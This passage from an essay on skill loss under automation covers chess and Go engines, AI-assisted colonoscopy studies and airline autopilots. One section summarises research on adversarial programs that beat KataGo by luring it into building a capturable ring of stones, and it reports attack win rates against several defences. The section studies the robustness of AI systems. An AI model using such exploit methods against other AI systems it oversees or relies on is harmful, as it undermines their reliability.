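Each grandmaster then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words.

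| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did no better on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn beside the king, then retreated it to that same square. The detour seems pointless until White gives up the queen three moves later. White then stands better because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king, and would otherwise be lost.

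The experiment was small, but it shows that even the best players in the world can probably learn something from a machine's internal workings. It had no control group that studied other AlphaZero games, so the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Answers also counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters would have scored higher even by adopting one of its mistaken preferences.

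Some of what makes a program strong may be hard to teach in human terms. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect familiar ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in its deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

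### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed that a program can be far stronger than any human and still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid. They trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo. Amateurs could easily beat the attacker, but it won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that examined about 4,000 positions per move, which was enough to outplay the best humans.

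The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often drops only one move before it loses the stones. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of games.

People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. Pelrine won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Players have since beaten several other leading Go programs this way.

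In response, KataGo's developer added ring positions to the program's training, which stopped the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against this defence and two others (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). The table shows how often the new attackers won when the defending program examined about 65,000 positions per move.

| Defence | Attacker's wins |
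|---|---:|
| KataGo after 17 months of training on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against ever-newer attackers | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against attacks the program had already faced, but attacks with slightly different rings still worked. The differences hardly matter to a person. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur can defend against these attacks "virtually 100% of the time", usually by capturing the attacker's stones inside the ring first.

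### Whether pupils share the flaw

No one appears to have studied whether players who train with KataGo misjudge rings more often than other players do. A researcher could find out by showing ring positions to both groups.

The indirect evidence suggests that people who learn from KataGo don't copy its error with rings. Novices need only a short explanation to defend against the trick that exploits it, and Go players learn early to check whether a group of stones could be captured. Rings are also rare in ordinary games, so someone who studies KataGo's moves would seldom see it mishandle one. The share of learners who copy this error (*a* in the earlier count of faulty work) is probably close to zero.

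The time it took to find the flaw, *T*, is less reassuring. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before they found it by training another program to search for one. A subtler error, such as slightly overrating a common opening, could last much longer. Players would have no strong intuition against it, and researchers who used KataGo to grade them would miss it.

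The chess computers give the best evidence that a machine's limits can affect the people who learn from it. Their users do not seem to have learned anything false, but they were worse at punishing blunders because the computers had seldom made any. This is a gap in skill rather than bias inheritance, but as with bias inheritance, an examiner would have to suspect it before testing for it.

### Many pupils with one teacher

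Players who study with similar programs may develop similar habits. As a column on the chess news site ChessBase points out, Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov once prepared their openings far better than their rivals did, but now every top player has excellent software. If the programs overrate an opening, a player's opponents have probably prepared from the same faulty advice and may not notice the error.

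The evidence that chess openings have become more alike is mostly anecdotal. TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* quotes the chess author Peter Doggers, who says that about five years earlier players gave up trying to gain a clear advantage from the opening. They now play odd moves so that opponents can't rely on what they have prepared. In one game the Indian grandmaster Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu chose a move that programs rate as inferior and that the commentator Peter Leko had not seen in 25 years. His opponent had to think without preparation, and Rameshbabu won.

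After AlphaGo, professional Go players began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game, which is some evidence against their play converging. If they had all copied the same few openings, their games would have matched previous games for longer. But they could still share general habits, such as a preference for certain moves in the corners, while playing those moves in a different order each time.

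Competition limits the danger, because a player who finds a weakness in everyone's preparation can use it to win games. But competition exposes only the mistakes that human opponents make. Players had little reason to look for KataGo's blind spot, because it would not have helped them beat other people. Contract lawyers may also have little reason to question a clause that their whole profession uses, at least until someone is hurt and sues.

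### Why games are a favourable case

Games give learners unusually clear feedback. Each game ends in a definite result within hours or days, and a player can try a bad idea many times without hurting anyone. By contrast, a faulty liability clause in a contract might cause no trouble for ten years.

Competitions also give players a reason to learn because, like the supervised programming finals, they ban help from machines. At chess tournaments, officials check players for earpieces and other electronics. Oxera's *Computer move?* explains that FIDE, the international chess federation, also uses a statistical system to estimate how strong a player's moves are. The ban is much harder to enforce online, and *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) describes cheating there as an epidemic.

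*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in conventional chess, in advanced or "centaur" chess, and in tournaments between chess programs. It found that the players' traditional abilities no longer gave them a competitive advantage where the rules allowed machines.

Work in most offices is closer to centaur chess than to professional Go, so a company that wants its staff to learn from AI as Go professionals have may need to require them to do some real work without it.

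## Colonoscopy before, during and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large intestine, then slowly pulls it back while looking for growths called polyps. Some polyps are *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer over several years. AI can help doctors find them, but in several clinics the same doctors also work without it, partly because researchers are running trials. These doctors' results are the best direct evidence on whether experienced people lose a skill when AI takes over part of it.

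### What the software does

The software analyses the camera's picture in real time and draws a coloured box around anything that resembles a polyp. It notices possible polyps for the doctor, who still has to steer the camera, decide whether each box marks a real polyp, and choose what to do about it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas. Some never appear on the screen because of the shape of the bowel, so the software cannot help with them, while others appear but the doctor does not recognise them.

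Clinics judge doctors by their *adenoma detection rate*, the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, so a patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one. The rate matters because it predicts patients' later risk of bowel cancer. In an Italian screening programme, patients whose doctors had the lowest rates were 2.35 times as likely to develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy as those whose doctors had the highest, according to the American College of Physicians' *Adenoma detection rate inversely associated with postcolonoscopy colorectal cancer after FIT screening* (2023).

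Doctors usually find more adenomas with AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomized trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. Studies of ordinary practice have often found less benefit. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried the software for three months, saw no improvement and stopped using it.

### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

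Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomized trial. After that, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The study left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, when doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

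| Examinations without AI | Before (795) | After (648) |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancer found | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but its true size could be anywhere from slight to severe. The rate dropped at all four centres, and most at the centre that started with the highest rate. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually good period there might simply have ended.

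During the same three months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days with AI, also below the 28.4% they found before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it. But the rate would also have fallen with and without AI if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

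### What else changed

This was a before-and-after study with no comparison group, and the patients differed between the two periods. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which could have lowered the detection rate, since doctors found adenomas in 15% of patients under 60 and 36% of older ones. The second period also had more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60. They could not adjust for everything, and for more than a third of patients they did not know the reason for the examination.

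Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. The centres used the freed time to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. The doctors may not have been busier overall, since screening had stopped, but the waiting-list patients could differ from those seen earlier. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so nobody can tell whether they hurried or looked just as long and noticed less.

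Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that the other rows of the table are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, since the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly and the number of advanced adenomas did not fall at all. This objection is weaker than it looks. Adenomas per examination dropped by about a fifth, roughly in line with the detection rate, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas are so rare that a fall of almost half could have gone undetected. Still, the figures give no evidence that the doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

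In December 2025 the journal printed several letters about the study and a reply from three of its authors. The three wrote that they had meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needed rigorous trials to find out whether the effect was real.

### Lost skill or a changed habit

Even if AI did cause the fall, deskilling may be the wrong word for it. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. They also still did almost half their examinations without AI, so they had kept in practice.

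An eye-tracking experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite suggests a possible mechanism. Doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when the AI was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a box to appear may keep the habit when working without AI. This resembles automation complacency, except that the doctor still pays less attention after the AI is off.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors who trust the AI to spot polyps might put more effort into getting a full view of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They think this is safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is off or misleading, and they recommend regular periods of work without it. But the Polish doctors already had regular days without AI, so if the fall was real, these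 were not enough to prevent it. Clinics might also have to check doctors' unaided detection rates and tell them when those rates drop.

### Before, during and after AI in Norway

A study that takes the AI away completely can show whether any loss of skill lasts. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other six had done more. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one.

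Instead of adenomas, the Norwegian researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp that was 5 millimetres or larger.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors clearly found more polyps while the AI was on. Afterwards, their rate was almost the same as it had been at first, once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. Without that adjustment the rate looks higher, because three of them, who had all started with below-average rates, did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed at any stage.

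Neither group was detectably better or worse after the AI was gone, but the study could easily have missed a modest loss. Pedersen and colleagues chose its size to detect a rise of five percentage points while the AI was in use. Judging by the number of examinations, they had roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a later five-point fall among the experienced doctors, but only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a two-point fall. Among the inexperienced doctors, the chance of detecting a five-point fall was slightly less than even. The confidence intervals for both groups include a loss of about five points.

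Results varied widely between doctors. One experienced doctor's rate fell from 36% to 28%, while another's rose from 14% to 28%. With only six or seven doctors in each group, a few unusual ones can hide a change in the rest.

### Why the two studies might disagree

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. If AI changes how doctors look at the screen, their old habits might return once they know the AI will no longer draw boxes on it.

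The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the software. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and people who pay little attention to an AI's suggestions cannot become very dependent on them. The inexperienced doctors, who did benefit, are a better test of whether reliance does harm, but the evidence on them is weaker because they did fewer examinations.

The two studies also measured different things. If the Polish doctors had become worse mainly at spotting tiny adenomas, their detection rate would have fallen, but the Norwegian measure would not have shown such a decline because it excluded polyps under 5 millimetres. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

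A Japanese study makes it harder to blame a decline in doctors' unaided detection on mixing days with and without AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed one hospital for three years. Half its examination rooms had the AI software, and its 53 doctors worked both with and without it throughout. Their unaided detection rate did not decline. It improved among doctors who started at 25% or higher and stayed about the same among the others.

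The Japanese study was much longer than the Polish one, but its three years also gave doctors time to improve through ordinary experience, which could have hidden a small loss caused by the AI. The researchers also did not assign patients at random. They compared 2,356 patients from each kind of room after matching them on recorded characteristics.

### Doctors who trained with the software

A beginner has no skill to lose, but may never acquire it if AI finds the polyps for them. Orzeszko and colleagues studied this at a single centre in Poland, where three doctors had trained with AI and three without. Training involved at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor did alone, without AI.

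The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found sessile lesions, which are flatter and harder to see, in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the AI had deskilled them, even though the software was the same product that the four Polish centres used.

Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the software's many false alarms may have helped. A trainee has to look closely at each box to decide whether it marks a polyp, and could develop the habit of inspecting everything carefully. The doctors trained with AI also seem to have spent about a minute longer on each inspection, but inspection times were missing for 38% of patients. If this explanation is right, the trainees learned from a tool that was meant to do part of the work, as customer-support agents did from their AI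 assistant.

However, the study compares only three doctors with three others. The 6,000 patients make each doctor's rate precise, but they do not show that the training caused the difference. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so two groups of three could easily differ by five points by chance. The study did not assign the trainees at random, they may have had different mentors, and the researchers had no record of their detection rates during training. The study is therefore weak evidence that training with AI works, though it is a good reason to run a randomized trial.

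### How large, how fast and how lasting

A typical loss of a few percentage points, or none at all, would fit the evidence better than the 6-point loss found in the Polish study. That figure, about a fifth of the original detection rate, is still the best estimate, but it comes from the study with the most other changes going on, and neither of the two later studies of practising doctors found any loss.

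If the loss is real, it can appear within three months, which is soon enough to matter for a clinic that is only trying out the software. That speed suggests a change in attention more than a slow decay of knowledge.

We don't yet know whether the loss is reversible. The Norwegian result is consistent with doctors recovering, but also with their never having got worse, because nobody tested them without AI during the months they used it. To settle this, researchers would need to measure a loss and then follow the same doctors after removing the AI. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order.

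None of these studies tested doctors who had worked only with AI for many years. The Polish and Japanese doctors kept doing some examinations without it, and many of the Norwegians used it for only about 100 examinations. A doctor who used AI for every examination for ten years could lose far more skill.

The studies also only partly test the assumption, in Singh and colleagues' model, that workers at least as good as the AI never lose skill. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI and showed no detectable loss of skill afterwards, which is consistent with the assumption. The Polish doctors might be a counterexample, but nobody measured how well the software would have done on its own.

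### What a missed polyp costs

Most missed adenomas do no harm. Many are small and would take years to become dangerous, if they ever did, and a later examination may find them. But a patient whose result appeared clear may not come back for years.

In a large American study, *Association of Physician Adenoma Detection Rates with Postcolonoscopy Colorectal Cancer* (2022), patients of doctors with above-average detection rates died of bowel cancer at about a quarter of the rate of other patients. The risk was low in both groups, so the difference came to about 1.2 deaths per 10,000 negative colonoscopies over seven years. The study compared different doctors, who may differ in other ways, so it cannot show exactly what happens when one doctor's rate falls by 6 points.

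Suppose a hospital that does 500 colonoscopies a month loses its AI to a cyberattack for one month, and its doctors' skills have declined as much as the Polish study suggests. About 30 more patients would go home with all their adenomas undetected than if the hospital had never used AI. These cases are the *D* in the earlier count of faulty work, the errors that come from lack of practice. Probably none of the 30 patients would die as a result, but the same outage across a whole country could cause deaths.

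The hospital also has to count what it gains while the AI is working. If AI raises detection by 8 points when it is on, as in the pooled trials, and lowers it by 6 when it is off, the hospital finds more adenomas overall as long as the AI is on for more than about 43% of examinations. The loss from a short outage would then be small compared with the benefit. But at the Polish centres, detection was lower than before even with the AI on, and on those figures no amount of use would make up for the loss.

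The extra adenomas that doctors find with AI may also matter less than the ones they miss without it. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East argue that a high detection rate used to be a sign of careful inspection, but that AI can raise it by pointing out tiny adenomas that the camera already shows. They note that the Japanese doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, and suggest that the AI's boxes might distract doctors from more serious growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answers that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some way the researchers had not recorded. Okumura's explanation seems more likely, but both sides agree that nobody knows whether AI prevents cancers.

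No randomized trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. The software also leads doctors to remove more harmless polyps, which carries a small risk. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Artificial intelligence applications in colonoscopy* explains that a trial called OperA, launched in 2022 with a planned 200,000 patients in 13 countries, should help show whether the extra detection saves lives. Until then, hospitals cannot tell how much loss of unaided skill the AI's benefits would justify.

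## Airline pilots and the autopilot

Unlike the doctors in the colonoscopy studies, many airline pilots have relied on machines for most of their careers. Most of these machines are not AI, but they do skilled work while a person watches, so they raise the same questions as an AI substitute.

An autopilot moves the controls and an autothrottle sets the engine power. A flight management computer tracks the aircraft's position and steers it from one point on the route to the next. A flight director displays bars that show the pilot how to steer, but doesn't move the controls itself. When all of these are switched on, the pilots mainly check that they are working correctly.

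### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why this job is harder than it looks. The paper is mainly about industrial plants but takes some examples from aviation. Bainbridge argues that designers see people as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. People are left with the tasks designers could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

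Taking over from a machine requires skills that watching it does not exercise. An experienced operator changes a setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only watched for years may be a novice again. People also recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves mostly by acting on it and seeing the result. Yet a machine usually needs help when something unusual happens, so the person taking over needs more skill than normal.

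Someone who takes over from a machine also starts without a feel for the current situation. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing. In an emergency, the person taking over may have only seconds to do this.

Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the staff may also be unable to tell when one of those decisions is wrong.

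Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the most spending on training. Singh and colleagues' model of the human fallback gives a similar result. Bainbridge also noted that people who had learned to control plants by hand ran the first automated ones, and warned that later generations would not have those skills.

Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. Bainbridge took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, though running the process manually would also have kept the operators in practice.

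### Why people stop checking

Bainbridge's paper relied mostly on reasoning and on studies of separate parts of the problem. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people catch a machine's failures. They had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand, while an automatic system was meant to detect malfunctions. It missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch.

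For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people with the changing one. But when people only had to watch for malfunctions, they caught the missed ones very well whether or not the system's reliability changed.

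The second result suggests that complacency is mostly about how people divide their attention. A pilot who checks a dependable system almost always finds it working, and checking takes time away from steering, which always needs attention. Checking less is therefore sensible until the system fails. When a system's reliability keeps changing, people have a reason to keep checking it. The experiment compared constant with changing reliability, so it doesn't show that a very reliable system makes people more complacent than a consistently unreliable one.

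A more reliable machine can be safer overall even if people watch it less closely. Suppose one system misses 100 faults out of 10,000 and its users catch 80 of those, so 20 get through. A better system misses only ten. Its users have stopped paying much attention and catch only three of those, so seven get through.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research that followed. They found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for people's attention, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. They also argued that automation bias depends on attention in much the same way. Someone who accepts a recommendation may not look closely at the evidence against it. Practice alone does not eliminate complacency, so training pilots to fly by hand will not necessarily make them better at watching an autopilot.

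### Which skills pilots keep

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. Only two ever practised with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all switched off.

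The pilots could still fly by hand. While approaching the airport area, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 5 of 48 occasions when flying by hand and on 1 of 48 with the autopilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had more trouble with missed approaches, in which they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown versions, they were more than 10 knots off the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions.

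The pilots did much worse at the mental tasks of flying. The researchers had them navigate with older radio equipment instead of the flight management computer. They also secretly turned off the system that warns of instrument failures, then made three instruments fail.

| Task | Pilots who made the error |
|---|---:|
| Did not set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Missed the point for abandoning the landing by 2 miles or more | 7 of 16 |
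| Descended below the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |
| Followed a faulty altimeter more than 300 feet off altitude | 12 of 16 |
| Followed a faulty heading indicator off course | 6 of 16 |
| Triggered the stall warning after the airspeed readings failed | 15 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the navigation test without making any of the errors the researchers counted. Nearly all the pilots noticed each instrument failure and said so, but about a third did not compare the faulty altimeter or heading indicator with the working ones elsewhere in the cockpit. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times.

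About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who use the time freed by automation to follow the flight keep their mental skills, while those who think about other things lose them. This is plausible, but easily distracted pilots might have made more errors even if they had never used automation.

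The study also had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so it shows which skills were weak but not how much they had declined. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that gives better evidence of decline. Participants were trained to fly by instruments and tested again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills had held up well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated significantly.

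Bainbridge's argument therefore seems to fit diagnosis and navigation better than steering. This matters for AI because the work people hand to chatbots is mostly mental. The machinery company's manager may forget which exceptions a liability clause needs, but will still know how to type a contract.

### Air France 447

In 2009 an airliner's speed readings failed over the Atlantic, and all 228 people on board died. The account below follows the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

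Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May. About three and a half hours later, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in charge. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its speed. The speed readings then disagreed, so the autopilot and autothrottle disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode that no longer prevented the aircraft from stalling.

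A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

| Time after autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The copilot at the controls takes over and raises the nose |
| 0:11 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and the copilot flying applies full power but keeps raising the nose |
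| About 1:00 | All three speed displays are correct again |
| About 1:37 | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The aircraft had climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed as it rose, and then stalled. None of the three pilots ever mentioned a stall. The stall warning stopped after 54 seconds because the aircraft's computers rejected the sensor readings it relied on whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. When the copilot finally lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to set off the alarm.

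The BEA lists several factors that help explain why the crew did not recover. The copilots had no high-altitude training in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings. The autopilot's disconnection startled them, and they did not coordinate well. No display clearly showed that the speed readings disagreed. The flight director's bars also disappeared and came back, at times showing the copilot a nose-up command. The BEA thinks the bars probably influenced the copilot, which would be automation bias, but it cannot be sure.

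Some of the copilots' mistakes may have come from their training. Their theory lessons had linked shaking of the airframe with flying too fast as well as with stalling, although on the A330 it happens only near a stall. The BEA suggests that the copilot flying may have felt the shaking and feared that the aircraft was going too fast. It also suggests that he may have remembered a nose-up angle of about 12.5 degrees from the procedure for a stall warning during take-off and used it at cruising altitude, where it was dangerous. If so, faulty or incomplete teaching went unnoticed through years of safe flights and then did harm when the autopilot disconnected. The copilots' teachers were human, but an AI tutor could teach the same kind of mistake.

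### What the crash does and does not establish

The copilots of Flight 447 had never trained for the situation they faced, so they may have lacked the necessary skill from the start. People often cite the flight as proof that automation erodes pilots' skills, but the BEA's evidence fits a lack of training better. Automation still contributed, because pilots almost never flew by hand at cruising altitude and had no other way to get that practice.

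Another common explanation is that copilots are reluctant to contradict their superiors. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) mentions this reluctance in connection with this crash. It can explain little of what went wrong at first, because the aircraft left its safe range of flight in less than a minute, before the captain returned. The BEA found that the more experienced copilot, who was not flying, had informally taken the lead.

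The courts have disagreed about who was to blame. In 2023 a lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France because it found "no indisputable link of causality" between their errors and the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 the Paris appeals court convicted both of corporate manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible". DW reports that both companies said they would appeal. Because the verdict concerns legal responsibility, it does not settle how much of the copilots' trouble came from lost skill.

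### Safer on average

Flying became far safer in the decades when automation spread. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022, an almost 40-fold drop in risk. If automation weakened pilots' skills, the effect was too small to prevent this improvement.

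Automation probably did a good deal to make flying safer, though engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and crew training also improved, and investigators learned from each crash. Automation does not get tired, and some of it prevents specific mistakes, such as flying into a mountain or stalling. An airline that banned autopilots to keep its pilots in practice would almost certainly make its flights more dangerous.

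The average accident rate can still hide a serious weakness. Suppose, as an invented example, that crews flying entirely by hand would have one fatal accident in every million flights. Autopilots prevent all of these accidents, but once in every 100,000 flights they disconnect in difficult conditions, and out-of-practice crews then lose one aircraft in 50. That makes one fatal accident in every 5 million flights, so passengers are five times as safe as before. But if practice would let crews lose only one aircraft in 500 after a disconnection, the rate would fall to one fatal accident in 50 million flights. Lack of practice therefore causes nine out of ten of the fatal accidents that remain with the autopilot.

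These deaths count toward *D*, the harm from being out of practice in the earlier count of faulty work. The average of *D* over all flights would be tiny, but all of the harm falls on a few flights.

People are also most likely to lose the help of automation when the work is hard. On Flight 447, the blocked probes disabled the autopilot and took away the speed readings that the pilots needed to fly without it. Similarly, a contract that is too unusual for the chatbot may also be beyond what the manager has practised. A company that tests its staff on easy work during a planned outage could overestimate how well they would cope if the AI failed.

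### Keeping pilots in practice

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Airlines do both. A simulator is in effect a tutor, because it trains pilots to fly without the autopilot. Airlines therefore combine a system that does the work for pilots with one that teaches them.

Regulators now require more of this practice. The BEA recommended that pilots regularly practice recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted a rule that gave American airlines until March 2019 to start training pilots in simulators to recover from a full stall and to fly by hand without reliable speed readings. European regulators have also introduced training in how to prevent and recover from a loss of control.

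Manual flying practice on real flights is mostly recommended rather than required. In 2013 the FAA warned airlines that errors in manual flying had increased and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Its 2022 guidance on flight path management also covers manual flying and monitoring automation, but airlines do not have to follow it. Pilots sensibly practice at quiet moments and in good weather, so the practice does not prepare them well for a sudden failure in a storm.

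The kind of practice matters too. Eleven of the 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on. The researchers think this probably isn't enough to keep pilots good at reading their instruments, because the flight director still works out how to steer. They recommend practising without the flight director, and practising navigation and fault diagnosis more often. An ordinary computer may be good enough for the navigation and fault practice.

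Training in diagnosis may have to be unpredictable to be of much use. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better in the study than those who did not. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may keep rehearsing the same few failures. The BEA similarly criticised the Flight 447 crew's training, in which pilots more or less knew what would go wrong, and recommended adding surprise to the exercises. Bainbridge had pointed out that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general ways of solving problems.

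Better design can reduce how much skill pilots need in an emergency. The BEA recommended that regulators consider a clear warning for unreliable speed readings and a display of the angle at which the wings meet the air. It also wanted the flight director to disappear or give correct commands during a stall warning. Changes like these help every crew at once, whereas each pilot has to keep practising to maintain their skills.

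How much practice a job requires depends partly on how long the work can wait. Bainbridge recommended that a process shut down automatically if stopping it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying. If the machinery company loses its chatbot, the manager can usually delay signing a contract until a lawyer has read it. As long as the company still has access to a lawyer, it can accept more loss of skill than an airline can.

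## Software agents that make mistakes on live systems

A *software agent* is an AI model that can run commands on a computer and chooses its own steps towards a goal someone has set. An autopilot, by contrast, can do only the few things its designers built it to do. Companies use agents to write code, move websites and manage databases, often on live systems that customers are using. The person in charge may see a command only after it has run.

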